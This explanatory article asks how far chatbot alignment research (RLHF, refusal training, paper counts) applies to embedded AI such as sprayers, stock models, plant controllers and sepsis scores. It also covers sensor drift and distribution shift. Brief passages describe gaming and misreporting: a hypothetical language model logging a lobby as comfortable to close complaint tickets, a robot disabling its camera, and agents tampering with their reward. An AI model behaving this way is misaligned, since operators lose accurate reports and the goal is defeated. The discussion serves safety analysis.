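# Does Alignment Research on Chatbots Carry Over to AI in Farming, Logistics, Industrial Control and Hospital Operations?

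## What is domain-embedded AI, and what does alignment mean for it?

Domain-embedded AI is artificial intelligence built into the operations of a farm, supply chain, industrial plant or hospital, so that its outputs change physical or operational decisions. It opens spray nozzles, orders stock, moves valves and calls doctors to a bedside. Most people know AI as the chatbot, a language model trained mainly to answer people in text. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers, their users or the people affected want. Its best-known methods developed around chatbots, and researchers disagree about how much of that work carries over to a sprayer or a gas plant. Some say the focus on chatbots neglects embedded systems. Others reply that safety engineers already work on making machinery safe, or that general-purpose language models will end up doing the embedded work.

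### Four systems in service

See & Spray is a weed sprayer that uses cameras on the boom and onboard processors to detect weeds at up to 15 miles per hour. It opens only the nozzles it needs, without a person approving each spray. John Deere (2025), the manufacturer, reports that farmers used it on more than five million acres in the 2025 season and cut non-residual herbicide use by nearly 50% on average. Farm Equipment reported from an August earnings call that about a third of the North American sprayers on order now include the technology. The model year 2027 version also estimates how much living plant matter it is passing over and adjusts the dose to match. The farmer chooses whether thicker crop gets more or less. In AgriNews' *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology* (2026), Deere's product manager explains that farmers can apply more fungicide where the crop is thick, or more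 nutrients where it is thin to help it catch up. The same plant matter reading can therefore call for opposite adjustments, depending on what the farmer is applying.

Tmall, Alibaba's retail platform, runs a stock-replenishment model for every product that Alibaba itself stocks and sells there: over 100,000 products in about 20 warehouses, or more than a million product-warehouse pairs. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, describe how it works. A neural network takes in the product's traits, its supplier's delivery time, recent and forecast demand, coming promotions, and the stock on hand and in transit. From the network's output the software computes a target stock level, and then

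order = max(target − stock on hand and in transit, 0).

Alibaba trains the network on the share of days that end with the product sold out and the average time a unit sits in the warehouse. These two measures conflict, so someone has to decide how much weight each gets. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a one-percentage-point drop in stockouts is worth about two days of storage under the deployed weights. When Alibaba rolled the model out widely in April 2025, storage time was one day shorter for imported goods and two days shorter for domestic goods than in a simulation of the old method, with no distinguishable difference in stockouts.

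At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several learned controllers directly control the unit that strips acid gases out of natural gas with an amine solvent. The automation company Yokogawa (2025) trained them in a simulator of the plant using reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a numerical reward. It then connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's own safety functions stayed in place. In Yokogawa's initial figures, the unit used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and around 5% less power, and operators intervened manually far less often.

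In the hospital example, the AI only alerts clinicians, who must act for patients to benefit. The Epic Deterioration Index, a feature of Epic's patient-record software, uses vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age to calculate a risk score every 15 minutes. At RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, a score of 60 or higher is a red alert, and Becker's Hospital Review reported that alerts go to a rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse. In July 2026, RWJBarnabas Health (2026) announced a study of 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals, in which the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the system was introduced. It is hard to tell how much of that drop is due to the score. According to Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*, the researchers credit a mixture of staff education, greater awareness and automatic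 alerts. Response teams also went to 37.5% of these patients' stays, up from 25.3%.

| | Chatbot | Weed sprayer | Stock model | Gas-plant controllers | Hospital alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | Text, images, files | Camera images of the field | Product traits, demand, promotions, stock | Process measurements | Vital signs, lab results, nursing notes, age |
| **Output** | Text | Nozzle on or off, dose | Order quantity | Control settings | Risk score and alert |
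| **Source of the objective** | Raters' preferences and the developer's rules | Examples of weeds; the farmer's dose settings | Company's weights on stockouts and storage time | Engineers' reward | Records of past patients who got worse |
| **Time until an error shows (rough)** | Often at once | Days to weeks; yield only at harvest | Weeks | Minutes to hours; wear takes longer | Hours to days |
| **Who can judge an output** | Often the user | Farmer or agronomist, in the field | Planner, once sales are in | Process engineer, with plant records | Clinician, at the bedside |
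| **Person between output and effect** | Yes, while it only talks | No; the farmer sets it up beforehand | Staff set the weights; there are too many orders to check each one | Not in routine running | Yes, the response team |

The row about judging matters most for what follows. A person can read two chatbot answers and say within a minute which is better, but can't say whether a shop should order 380 or 420 bottles of shampoo without waiting to see what sells. Even the sales figures may not show which order was better, because they leave out the sales the shop lost while the shelf was empty. Alibaba has to infer those lost sales from the time of day the product ran out.

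The distinction in the last row has exceptions. Some embedded AI is supervised. A person checks every hospital alert, for example, although no one checks each individual output of a sprayer. A chatbot also loses its human check as soon as someone connects it to software that carries out what it writes.

### Predictors, controllers and language models

The debate about alignment and embedded AI often runs together three kinds of system that fail in different ways.

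A narrow predictor estimates one thing. Its estimate can be wrong, but it does not plan how to change the world. The deterioration score is a clear example, as is the weed detector inside See & Spray, although there a fixed rule uses the estimate directly to trigger herbicide spraying.

A learned controller picks actions, and training shapes it by their consequences. The Fadhili and Tmall systems belong here. These systems work in a closed loop, meaning that their actions change the measurements they act on next. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, print the whole objective of one such controller, which sets chilled-water valves in hotels every five minutes from 21 inputs. In outline it is

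reward = 0.4 × comfort + 0.6 × energy − a charge for moving the valve − a charge for having it open.

Comfort costs nothing while the temperature stays within half a degree Celsius of the setpoint and reaches its full penalty at two degrees. Energy use above a target loses points; use below it earns none. Everything this controller "wants" is in that line, and an engineer can read it. (So far it has run only in shadow mode on 104 units: the software logs its advice and never carries it out.)

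General language models given operational work are the newest of the three. A company takes a model that learned from text, gives it documents and software tools, and has it plan maintenance or reschedule deliveries. When such a model takes a series of actions instead of only replying, people call it an agent. Nobody has written the model's objective down in a single line, and it keeps habits from training that had nothing to do with the company's operations.

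For now, these models mostly operate at a distance from the machinery. The US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies describe the usual layout in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes. The guidance divides a plant into layers. Predictive models work in the layers from the sensors up to site-wide supervision, and language models typically work above them on the business networks, perhaps with data exported from below. The agencies also advise operators to limit active control by any AI without a human in the loop, a limit Fadhili had already gone beyond. For cooling systems, Ali and colleagues cite a 2026 review of 66 studies that rates language models as research-stage for autonomous control and better suited to a layer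 around conventional controllers. Such reviews lag behind the models, so the layout may not last. On farms, an assistant is already available alongside equipment such as sprayers. High Plains Journal's *Deere introduces JD, AI assistant* (2026) describes a tool that turns years of field and machine data into advice and leaves the decisions to the farmer.

### How developers train a chatbot to behave

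Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward answers that people rate highly. The developer starts with a language model that has already learned to continue text and has it write several answers to the same prompt. People then say which answer they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which one people will choose. Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of one point predicts that about 73% of raters will pick the higher-scoring answer. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This last step is the same kind of procedure that trained the Fadhili controllers, but engineers write a valve controller's reward as a formula. Chatbot developers have to learn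 theirs from thousands of human judgements because nobody has a formula for a good answer.

Safety training uses many of the same methods to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, even when a user disguises them. The developer writes down what the model should refuse, and testers try to get around the refusals. The developer then adds the successful attempts to the training data, each paired with the response it would have preferred. The data also needs harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer, or the model learns to refuse those as well. Some developers use another model to do much of the grading of responses against a written list of principles. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this training from safeguarding, in which separate filters screen a finished model's inputs or outputs.

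The hotel valve controller is protected by ordinary code rather than by anything like a trained refusal. Whatever position the network outputs, the code lets the valve move by at most ten percentage points per cycle, and training cannot change that limit. Safety training, by contrast, gives a model a strong tendency rather than a hard limit. But the code restricts only how fast the valve moves, so the valve can still reach the wrong position through a series of permitted moves.

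### Two senses of "aligned"

The word "alignment" causes much of the trouble. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used it in a narrow sense, in which an AI is aligned with an operator H if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". He later called this "intent alignment", for instance in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). It concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes them is still aligned, though mistaken, if H likes oranges instead.

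In the wide sense, a system is aligned when its effects match what people want. The apples are then a failure of alignment, and so is any other bad result, whether it comes from a false belief, poor skill or a faulty instrument. Christiano thought a broader definition was defensible but liked it less, because it includes problems that seemed less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

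Varshney and colleagues observe that companies that build chatbots usually use "alignment" in yet another sense, for the training that makes a model follow instructions and be helpful, harmless and honest in every context. Outside the chatbot industry, the meaning has shifted further. *ORPR* (2025), which presents a stock-replenishment model, calls reinforcement learning its "alignment mechanism" and uses an algorithm first developed for tuning language models, but it trains the network to match the decision patterns of operations research. Two people who agree that "alignment methods work on inventory" may therefore mean different things.

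A drifting sensor, one whose readings slowly move away from the true value, shows how much the narrow and wide senses of alignment differ. Suppose a controller with the reward printed above cools a hotel lobby to a setpoint of 23 °C, and over some months the thermometer comes to read 1.5 degrees too low. When the lobby is at 24.5 °C, the thermometer reads 23. The controller's reward therefore registers perfect comfort, so the controller leaves the valve where it is and saves energy while the guests are too warm. This is an alignment failure in the wide sense, since the effect is not what the guests or the manager want, but in the narrow sense only the thermometer is at fault. A devoted human caretaker with the same false reading would also have left the valve alone, and recalibrating the thermometer fixes the problem without changing the reward or the network.

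It is doubtful whether the narrow sense of alignment applies to this controller at all. Christiano noted that the question may lose its meaning at very low capabilities, as when an assistant cannot recognise its operator. The valve network receives 21 numbers, and none of them represents a manager with wishes. Saying that the network is "trying" to maximise its reward does not solve the problem. Christiano warned against equating a system's motives with the objective that shaped it, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet few people aim at that in daily life. The same doubt applies to the sprayer, the stock model and the deterioration score. The narrow sense would therefore exclude most embedded AI, but this does not show that the harm such systems can cause is small.

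The narrow question applies again if a language model controls the same valve, with the manager's instructions in its prompt. The bad thermometer would mislead it just as easily, and that would still be an honest mistake. But if the model also had the guests' complaints and recorded the lobby as comfortable in order to close the ticket, that would be a failure in both senses, and recalibrating the thermometer would not fix it.

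## How much alignment research is about conversational models?

Alignment research did not start with chatbots. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda on AI accidents, describes five problems using the running example of an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a negative side effect). It might switch off its own camera so that it finds no mess, which is reward hacking: scoring well on the measured objective in a way that defeats its purpose. It can't ask the staff about every stray object before throwing it away, so it has to learn from occasional checks (scalable oversight). While experimenting with mopping, it might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration). Finally, cleaning methods that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. This is an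 example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it encounters in use.

These problems apply to the Fadhili gas plant or Alibaba's stock model at least as well as to a robot. The agenda barely covered systems that talk. Amodei and colleagues thought that software that only makes recommendations to people, such as a speech system, had fairly little potential to cause harm. They contrasted it with machines that control industrial processes, which can do harm "in a way that humans cannot necessarily correct or oversee".

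### The move to language

Three years later, two of the same authors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked with Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) on *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which applied an early version of RLHF to OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Most earlier work on learning rewards from people had used simple simulated environments. The team moved to text because they reasoned that people usually express complicated values in words, so a system needs language to learn those values.

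The experiment also showed how convenient text is for collecting human judgements. Raters saw four passages and picked the best. About 5,000 choices were enough to change the model's style, and raters then preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarising took 60,000 choices and worked less well. The models mostly learned to copy whole sentences, perhaps because copying is an easy way to be accurate and raters were relying on quick rules of thumb. The researchers agreed only about 60% of the time on which of four passages was best. Still, they could buy tens of thousands of human judgements from a labelling company, and nobody could do that for shampoo orders.

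In early 2021 this was still a minority interest. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, noted that most discussion of alignment assumed a system acting on a person's behalf, often physically, and that systems restricted to producing text had received comparatively little attention. They gave several reasons to change this:

- Language models were improving quickly.
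- A system that can only write has fewer ways to take control of its surroundings, so it looked like the easier case to start with.
- It might be able to explain itself in words that people understand.
- Digital products usually spread faster than physical ones, so the problems could arrive sooner.

They also admitted that the boundary was fuzzy, since someone could always connect a language model's output to physical machinery.

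By the end of that year a group at Anthropic, again including Amodei and Olah, had made the text assistant its main test bed. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) complained that most alignment research dealt with very specialised systems, tested one technique on part of the problem, or stayed speculative. General-purpose models now existed, so they saw no good excuse for not tackling alignment directly. Because people can ask a text assistant anything, it can fail in many different ways, and researchers can use it to compare different techniques. They defined an aligned AI as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Some of the same people had considered industrial machines the more worrying case in 2016, but by 2021 they regarded work on specialised systems as a less direct way to study alignment.

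That three-word definition stuck, and Varshney and colleagues think it has narrowed the field. They want developers to align models not only to such general values but also to a particular group, a particular time and place, and the knowledge or skills a job requires. One of their examples is a company rule that a manager must approve a trip before anyone books the flights. A hospital or a warehouse has hundreds of rules like that, and a model can be helpful, honest and harmless without knowing any of them. Varshney and colleagues also quote Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who argue that rewards can adequately align a system only when its job is narrow enough for a reward function to sum up the values at stake. If so, the hotel valve controller is a better candidate for reward-based alignment than a chatbot. However, Varshney and colleagues wrote a position paper about language models and did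 not count what researchers study.

### Counting conference papers

The largest recent count comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black communities. To answer that question, Silva and Oduro sorted 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics from 2020 to 2025. They found no safety paper whose abstract mentioned these communities.

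The researchers sorted the papers in two stages. First, a language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. In unclear cases, it favored safety or ethics, which produced 3,172 candidates for safety. A second model with longer instructions then scored how central safety was to each candidate, and the researchers dropped those where safety was a minor topic, leaving 2,182.

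Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Most of the growth is very recent, as the 2023 figure was only 160. Three topics make up 72% of the total:

| Topic | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 761 |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its failures | 422 |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as intended, as RLHF does | 398 |

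The topics of safety papers have also changed. In 2020, more than half were about understanding models. By 2025, that share had fallen to about a third, and 60% were about attacking models, constraining them or testing them for threats. Silva and Oduro connect the change to large language models, noting that work on red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards all grew as companies released chat models.

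The study did not label papers by the kind of model they examined, so the 72% can't be read as the share of safety research that is about chatbots. The study counts interpretability work as safety research even when it uses toy models, and at least one of the papers is about image generators. Most of the safety research may well be about conversational models, but that is a guess based on the papers' topics.

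The types of evidence these papers use are a better guide to how far the research reaches into working systems. Automated metrics appear in 94% of the safety papers. Only 0.8%, around 17 papers in six years, draw on a deployed system, and 0.4%, around nine papers, audit one. In ethics research, the shares for deployed systems and audits are each close to 5%. Safety researchers at these conferences seldom study any system outside the laboratory, including chatbots, which partly explains the shortage of safety research from working farms and plants.

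To check the labels, a model from a different company repeated the first stage on a sample. After weighting, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper for 98% of the corpus. They agreed less on how central safety was to a paper, so the total of 2,182 is less certain than the trend, which looks much the same with or without the second stage.

### When robustness counts as safety

A good part of the apparent gap comes from how Silva and Oduro define safety research. They count work as safety if it is about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this narrow definition because leading AI companies use it in their own safety policies. They put research on robustness, uncertainty and explanation for "narrow or deployed models" in the separate reliability class.

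Under one of their rules, research on resisting adversarial inputs (inputs altered to fool a model) counts as safety if the model is a language model or an agent, but as reliability if it is a narrow vision model. The safety class therefore excludes some research on embedded AI, such as a paper on protecting a weed detector from doctored images, while including a paper on protecting a chatbot from doctored prompts. With this rule, the safety class was bound to consist largely of work on language models.

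It would help to know how big the reliability class is, but the study does not report its size. Reliability and general machine learning together hold 60,916 papers, with no split between them. The nearest thing to an answer is a comparison in an appendix with Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used a broader definition of safety that includes robustness, and Silva and Oduro were able to match 1,882 of the papers that they had called safety. Here is where those papers landed under the narrower scheme:

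| Silva and Oduro's class | Share of the 1,882 papers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 27.3% | 514 |
| Reliability | 31.0% | 583 |
| General machine learning | 32.1% | 604 |
| Ethics | 9.6% | 181 |

Counting reliability research as well as safety research would more than double the total in this sample. That ratio can't be applied to the whole field, because someone had already judged every paper in the sample to be about safety. The general machine learning row includes work on conservative reinforcement learning, which, roughly speaking, steers a learned controller away from actions it has little data on. This may be the most relevant research in the table for someone running a gas plant, but the narrow count leaves it out.

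The two studies arrive at similar percentages even though they largely counted different papers. Roytburg and Miller classed 2,874 of 102,329 papers (2.8%) as purely safety, and Silva and Oduro's figure works out at 3.1%. Because the papers differ so much, the similar percentages don't mean that the studies confirmed each other.

### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 were about safety or reliability. The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, most of it before release.

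Strauss and colleagues then searched all the papers for high-stakes subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers touched on any of them, compared with 6% of the universities'. These are shares of all generative AI research, not of safety research alone. For medicine, after splitting credit for jointly written papers, they counted 9 corporate papers and 53 academic ones, though their text gives 57 for the universities. The universities published a little over twice as many papers overall, so their larger output doesn't fully explain the gap in medicine.

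The medical count is crude. It included papers that mention hospitals, clinicians or health insurance in the title or abstract, so it would miss a paper that mentioned only patients and wards. Only about a quarter of the papers counted were about safety.

A more basic problem for embedded AI is that a paper from the main database could enter the collection only if its title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT", "transformer" or "foundation model". A few papers on narrow systems may have been included, because some forecasting systems use the transformer, the network design behind most language models. But a typical paper on a valve controller or a patient-deterioration score would have been left out. The study can therefore support the claim that people who write about generative AI rarely mention hospitals, but it can't measure how much research there is on the safety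 of the narrow systems that hospitals run. Its list of high-stakes subjects also has no entry for farming, logistics or industry.

### The field before the chatbot boom

In their review *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) started from a wider definition and found a very different field. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for work on safe, robust or aligned AI, and followed references from 11 influential papers. After reading the results in full, they kept 383 papers.

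Chatbots are a small part of this collection. The researchers mapped which terms occur together and found four clusters. One was safe reinforcement learning, which is largely about controlling an agent within set limits in an uncertain environment. Another was supervised learning, which focuses on accuracy and handling noisy data. The most common risk in the papers was noise and outliers, meaning corrupted or unusual inputs. Training language models on human feedback appears as one example under another heading, lack of control enforcement.

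This is much closer to what a plant engineer worries about, but it falls short in two ways. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks into eight types, and conditions that change over time were the second least common, ahead of only "undesirable behavior", which includes agents that tamper with their own reward. Yet a crop model faces changing conditions every season. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also found that most studies of safe reinforcement learning tested their methods in simulation, and that real-world tests of physical AI systems were relatively scarce.

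Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh ran their search on 1 November 2023, which explains part of the contrast with the newer counts. In Silva and Oduro's data, safety papers more than tripled the following year, from 160 to 580. With that much new work, language models could have become the centre of the field without the older research shrinking.

### Where a paper about a valve would go

Suppose an engineer publishes a way for the hotel valve controller to notice that its thermometer has drifted. This is how the paper would probably fare in each count:

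| Count | Papers examined | Classed as safety | The valve paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290, from ten conferences | 2,182 | Reliability or general machine learning; absent if it appeared in a journal |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329, from twelve conferences | 2,874 | Possibly safety, if the abstract used the right terms; absent if it appeared in a journal |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 on generative AI, from eleven institutions | 1,178 | Absent, unless the controller used a language model or a transformer |
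| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 2,783, from databases and reference lists | 383 | Included only if the method had lessons beyond hotel cooling |

As the last row shows, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out papers whose contribution was too specific to one application. That is sensible in a review of general methods, but it excludes much of the writing about irrigation, warehouses or boilers. Even the count most favourable to embedded AI will therefore understate how much research there is on it.

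Robot safety has its own literature. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of AI that perceives and acts in the physical world, draws on more than 500 works, although it describes the field as "in its infancy". Another survey, *From bits to atoms* (2026), sorts earlier surveys on the safety and security of robots and AI systems into six groups. Little of this research seems to reach people who work on language models. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers 85 papers on the security of language-model agents and reports none on agents with physical bodies.

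Research on safety-critical AI has also included little work on language. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a review of research on approving learned systems for uses where failure could be disastrous, included no papers specific to language processing. It suggested that language researchers rarely wrote about such uses at the time.

None of this gives a figure for farming, logistics or industrial control. *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?* (Askarpour et al., 2021) breaks down its search results by application domain, which is the right kind of count, but it covers 2015 to 2020, before the boom in chat models. A search for a newer count covering those three areas found nothing. The existing numbers are good evidence that language models now dominate what AI conferences publish as safety research. But most work on the safety of sprayers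 and gas plants would appear in other journals and under other names, so the numbers are poor evidence that nobody is doing it.

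## What happens when sensors or surroundings change?

An AI model can start to fail although nobody has altered it, because something around it has changed. The drifting thermometer in the hotel lobby is one example. To compare it with other changes, it helps to treat a model's data as pairs of an input x and an outcome y, and to split the probability of each pair in two:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y given x)

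Here p(x) describes which inputs turn up and how often, and p(y given x) describes what tends to go with them.

Sometimes only the inputs change. A model trained to recognise leaf diseases from photographs with a plain background may receive photographs from a field, with soil, weeds and shadows in them. The disease marks the leaf in the same way, but the model was not trained on pictures like these.

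Sometimes the relation between input and outcome changes. Suppose a mine estimates how much rock there is in a tank of slurry from the pressure at the bottom. If a litre of slurry weighs 1.5 kg and a litre of solid rock weighs 2.7 kg, rock makes up about 29% of the slurry's volume. If the mine moves on to heavier rock, at 3.2 kg a litre, the same pressure means rock makes up only about 23%. A model that learned from the old rock would still estimate 29%, even though the instruments work and their readings look normal.

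A sensor can also change while everything else stays the same, as when a greenhouse thermometer starts to read 2 °C low. The model receives only the readings, so in its data this looks like one of the other changes. Whoever fixes the problem needs to know the cause, because replacing the thermometer is better than retraining the model on bad readings.

### A greenhouse with perfect records

Suppose a grower sets a greenhouse to 22 °C and the thermometer reads 2 °C low. When the air is at 22, the thermometer reads 20, so the controller turns up the heating. By the time the reading reaches 22, the air is at 24. In general,

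reading = true temperature + sensor error,

and a good controller makes the reading equal the setpoint. The true temperature therefore settles at

setpoint − sensor error = 22 − (−2) = 24 °C.

The logged value stays at 22 all day, even though the true value is different. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) describes the same effect in a machine that splits water with electricity. If the controller doesn't allow for the sensor fault, the measured current settles at the setpoint but the true current does not.

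Once the temperature has settled, no analysis of the log can find the fault, because a good thermometer in a greenhouse at 22 °C would produce the same log as the bad one in a greenhouse at 24 °C. In an unheated greenhouse, someone might notice that the readings had become low for the weather, but here the controller turns up the heating until they return to 22 °C.

Evidence that a thermometer is wrong has to come from another source. A second thermometer would read 24, and the disagreement would show that one of the two is wrong but not which one. A third would usually identify the faulty one.

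The heating offers another check. In steady conditions, the heat going in equals the heat leaking out, which is roughly proportional to the temperature difference between inside and outside. If the greenhouse loses 10 kW for each degree of difference and it is 5 °C outside, holding 22 °C should take 170 kW. If the heater is delivering 190 kW, the air inside is probably at 24 °C, although an open vent would also explain the extra 20 kW. *Robust sensor fault diagnosis and validation in HVAC systems* applies this idea to central cooling plants by searching for the set of sensor errors that makes all the energy and mass balances add up best over a period.

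*IOGRUCloud* (Vakhnovskyi, 2026) describes a climate-control system used in more than 30 commercial indoor farms in the United States. Vakhnovskyi, who founded the company that makes the system, reports that sensor drift degraded control more than the control algorithms did. After the first year, false alarms from drift had become the leading maintenance issue, so the company made the system use the median of neighbouring sensors and flag any sensor that strays too far from the rest.

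With three thermometers, taking the median filters out a single bad reading. But the paper lists two to four per zone, and the median of two readings is their average. With two, half of a bad sensor's error would get through until the system flagged it, and the greenhouse in the example would settle at 23 °C. Thermometers of the same age and model may also drift together, which would shift the median too.

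Some sensor drift does little harm. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated 20 building zones for 30 days, with a controller that boosts ventilation when carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 parts per million. He compared its decisions with those of an ideal controller that received the true values. They differed 2.59% of the time with ordinary drift and 7.00% of the time with eight times as much, but even with the greater drift, air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed.

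That result depends on the set-up. The simulated drift wandered up and down at random, and under ordinary drift the controller boosted needlessly about as often as it failed to boost. Boosting also achieved little in this building. Carbon dioxide was over the limit 48.2% of the time with no boosts and 41.3% of the time with ideal control, so even a sensor that never triggered a boost would have added only about seven percentage points to the time over the limit. Unlike the simulated drift, the greenhouse thermometer's error pushes the temperature in the same direction every hour.

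### From laboratory leaves to field leaves

Some of the starkest results on changed inputs come from models that diagnose plant diseases. In *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition*, Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on different collections of photographs. PlantVillage contains 54,306 pictures from the United States, taken in laboratory conditions against uniform backgrounds, while PlantDoc contains 2,569 pictures taken in the field in India. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine how often a diagnosis is right with how many of the cases of each disease the model finds.

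| Training photographs | Score on new PlantVillage photographs | Score on new PlantDoc photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlantVillage (laboratory) | 99.07 | 12.88 |
| PlantDoc (field) | 34.08 | 58.09 |
| Six collections pooled | 98.87 | 39.64 |

The laboratory-trained model often failed to name even the crop in field photographs. Its score on that easier task fell from 99.67 to 24.11.

Pooling six photo collections from five countries tripled the field score, and Nalwanga and colleagues conclude that varied data now matters more than model design. But the pool included PlantDoc's training photographs, and a model trained on those alone did much better than the pooled model. The PlantDoc photographs made up less than 2% of the pool, so they may have had little influence on training. The pooled model also had more diseases to choose from, which makes the task harder.

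*AgriPath* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Networks trained only on laboratory images scored above 96 in the laboratory and below 7 in the field. Training on both kinds of image raised the field score to about 70 to 75, and training on field images alone raised it to as high as 78.8. Adding laboratory images may therefore not help much if a model will only be used in fields.

*TinyCNN* (2026) looks for the reason with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. As accuracy collapsed on PlantDoc, the highlighted areas moved from the leaf to the background. This fits the idea that background clutter misleads the network, though Grad-CAM can't prove it.

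The loss is sometimes smaller. *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification* (2026) tested 14 networks trained on public images on 180 images collected in a commercial orchard. On average the networks lost 26.5% of their F1 score, though two did not get worse. Retraining a whole network on local images brought the best score to about 93, but adjusting only its final stage was rarely enough. These figures are rough because there were so few images.

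Sometimes the camera is what changes. Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé (2026), in *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs*, worked with photographs that Kenyan maize farmers took for crop insurance. A missed case of damage costs a farmer a payout, while a false alarm costs the insurer an unnecessary review. Their system uses two models in a row. The first passes on any photograph that might show damage, and the second decides whether the cause is drought or weeds. The researchers then added random noise to the first model's input, to imitate a poor phone camera:

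| | Clean photographs | Noisy photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged crops the first model caught | 96.9% | 99.7% |
| Healthy crops it recognised | 45.5% | 11.0% |
| Photographs it passed on | 85.6% | 96.8% |

The noise made the first model catch more damage but left it almost useless as a filter. The second model's accuracy did not change, but only because the researchers gave it clean copies of the photographs.

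Hagbe and colleagues credit the two-stage design with making the system err on the side of caution, but the single model they compared it with did the same. Under noise, the share of damaged crops that model caught rose from 91.2% to 97.3%, while the share of healthy crops it recognised fell from 72.2% to 31.6%. The noise seems to make maize look damaged to either system, so the caution may come more from these photographs than from the design. A different camera fault could make the system miss damaged crops instead, which costs farmers money.

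### One sepsis score, many hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, the company behind the deterioration score at RWJBarnabas Health, released a sepsis score in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The software recalculates the score for every patient every 15 minutes.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) made the score notorious. It tested the score on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, which means that a random patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than a random patient without it. A coin toss would give 50%. The system alerted staff to 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

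Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but moving the model to a new hospital does not fully explain the gap. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan institute IHPI, the co-author Karandeep Singh explains that the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when clinicians acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition had little clinical value.

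Still, hospitals do differ, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of this first version. According to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the score did worse in hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. Sepsis may be harder to detect in patients who are already very ill.

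COVID-19 then changed the patients within each hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each hospital's first case. The number of patients fell 35%, but daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained.

Part of the increase came from changed inputs, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. The relation between inputs and outcomes may also have changed, if the new virus produced vital signs that had previously indicated bacterial sepsis. The study counted alerts without measuring their accuracy, so it can't separate the effects of these two changes.

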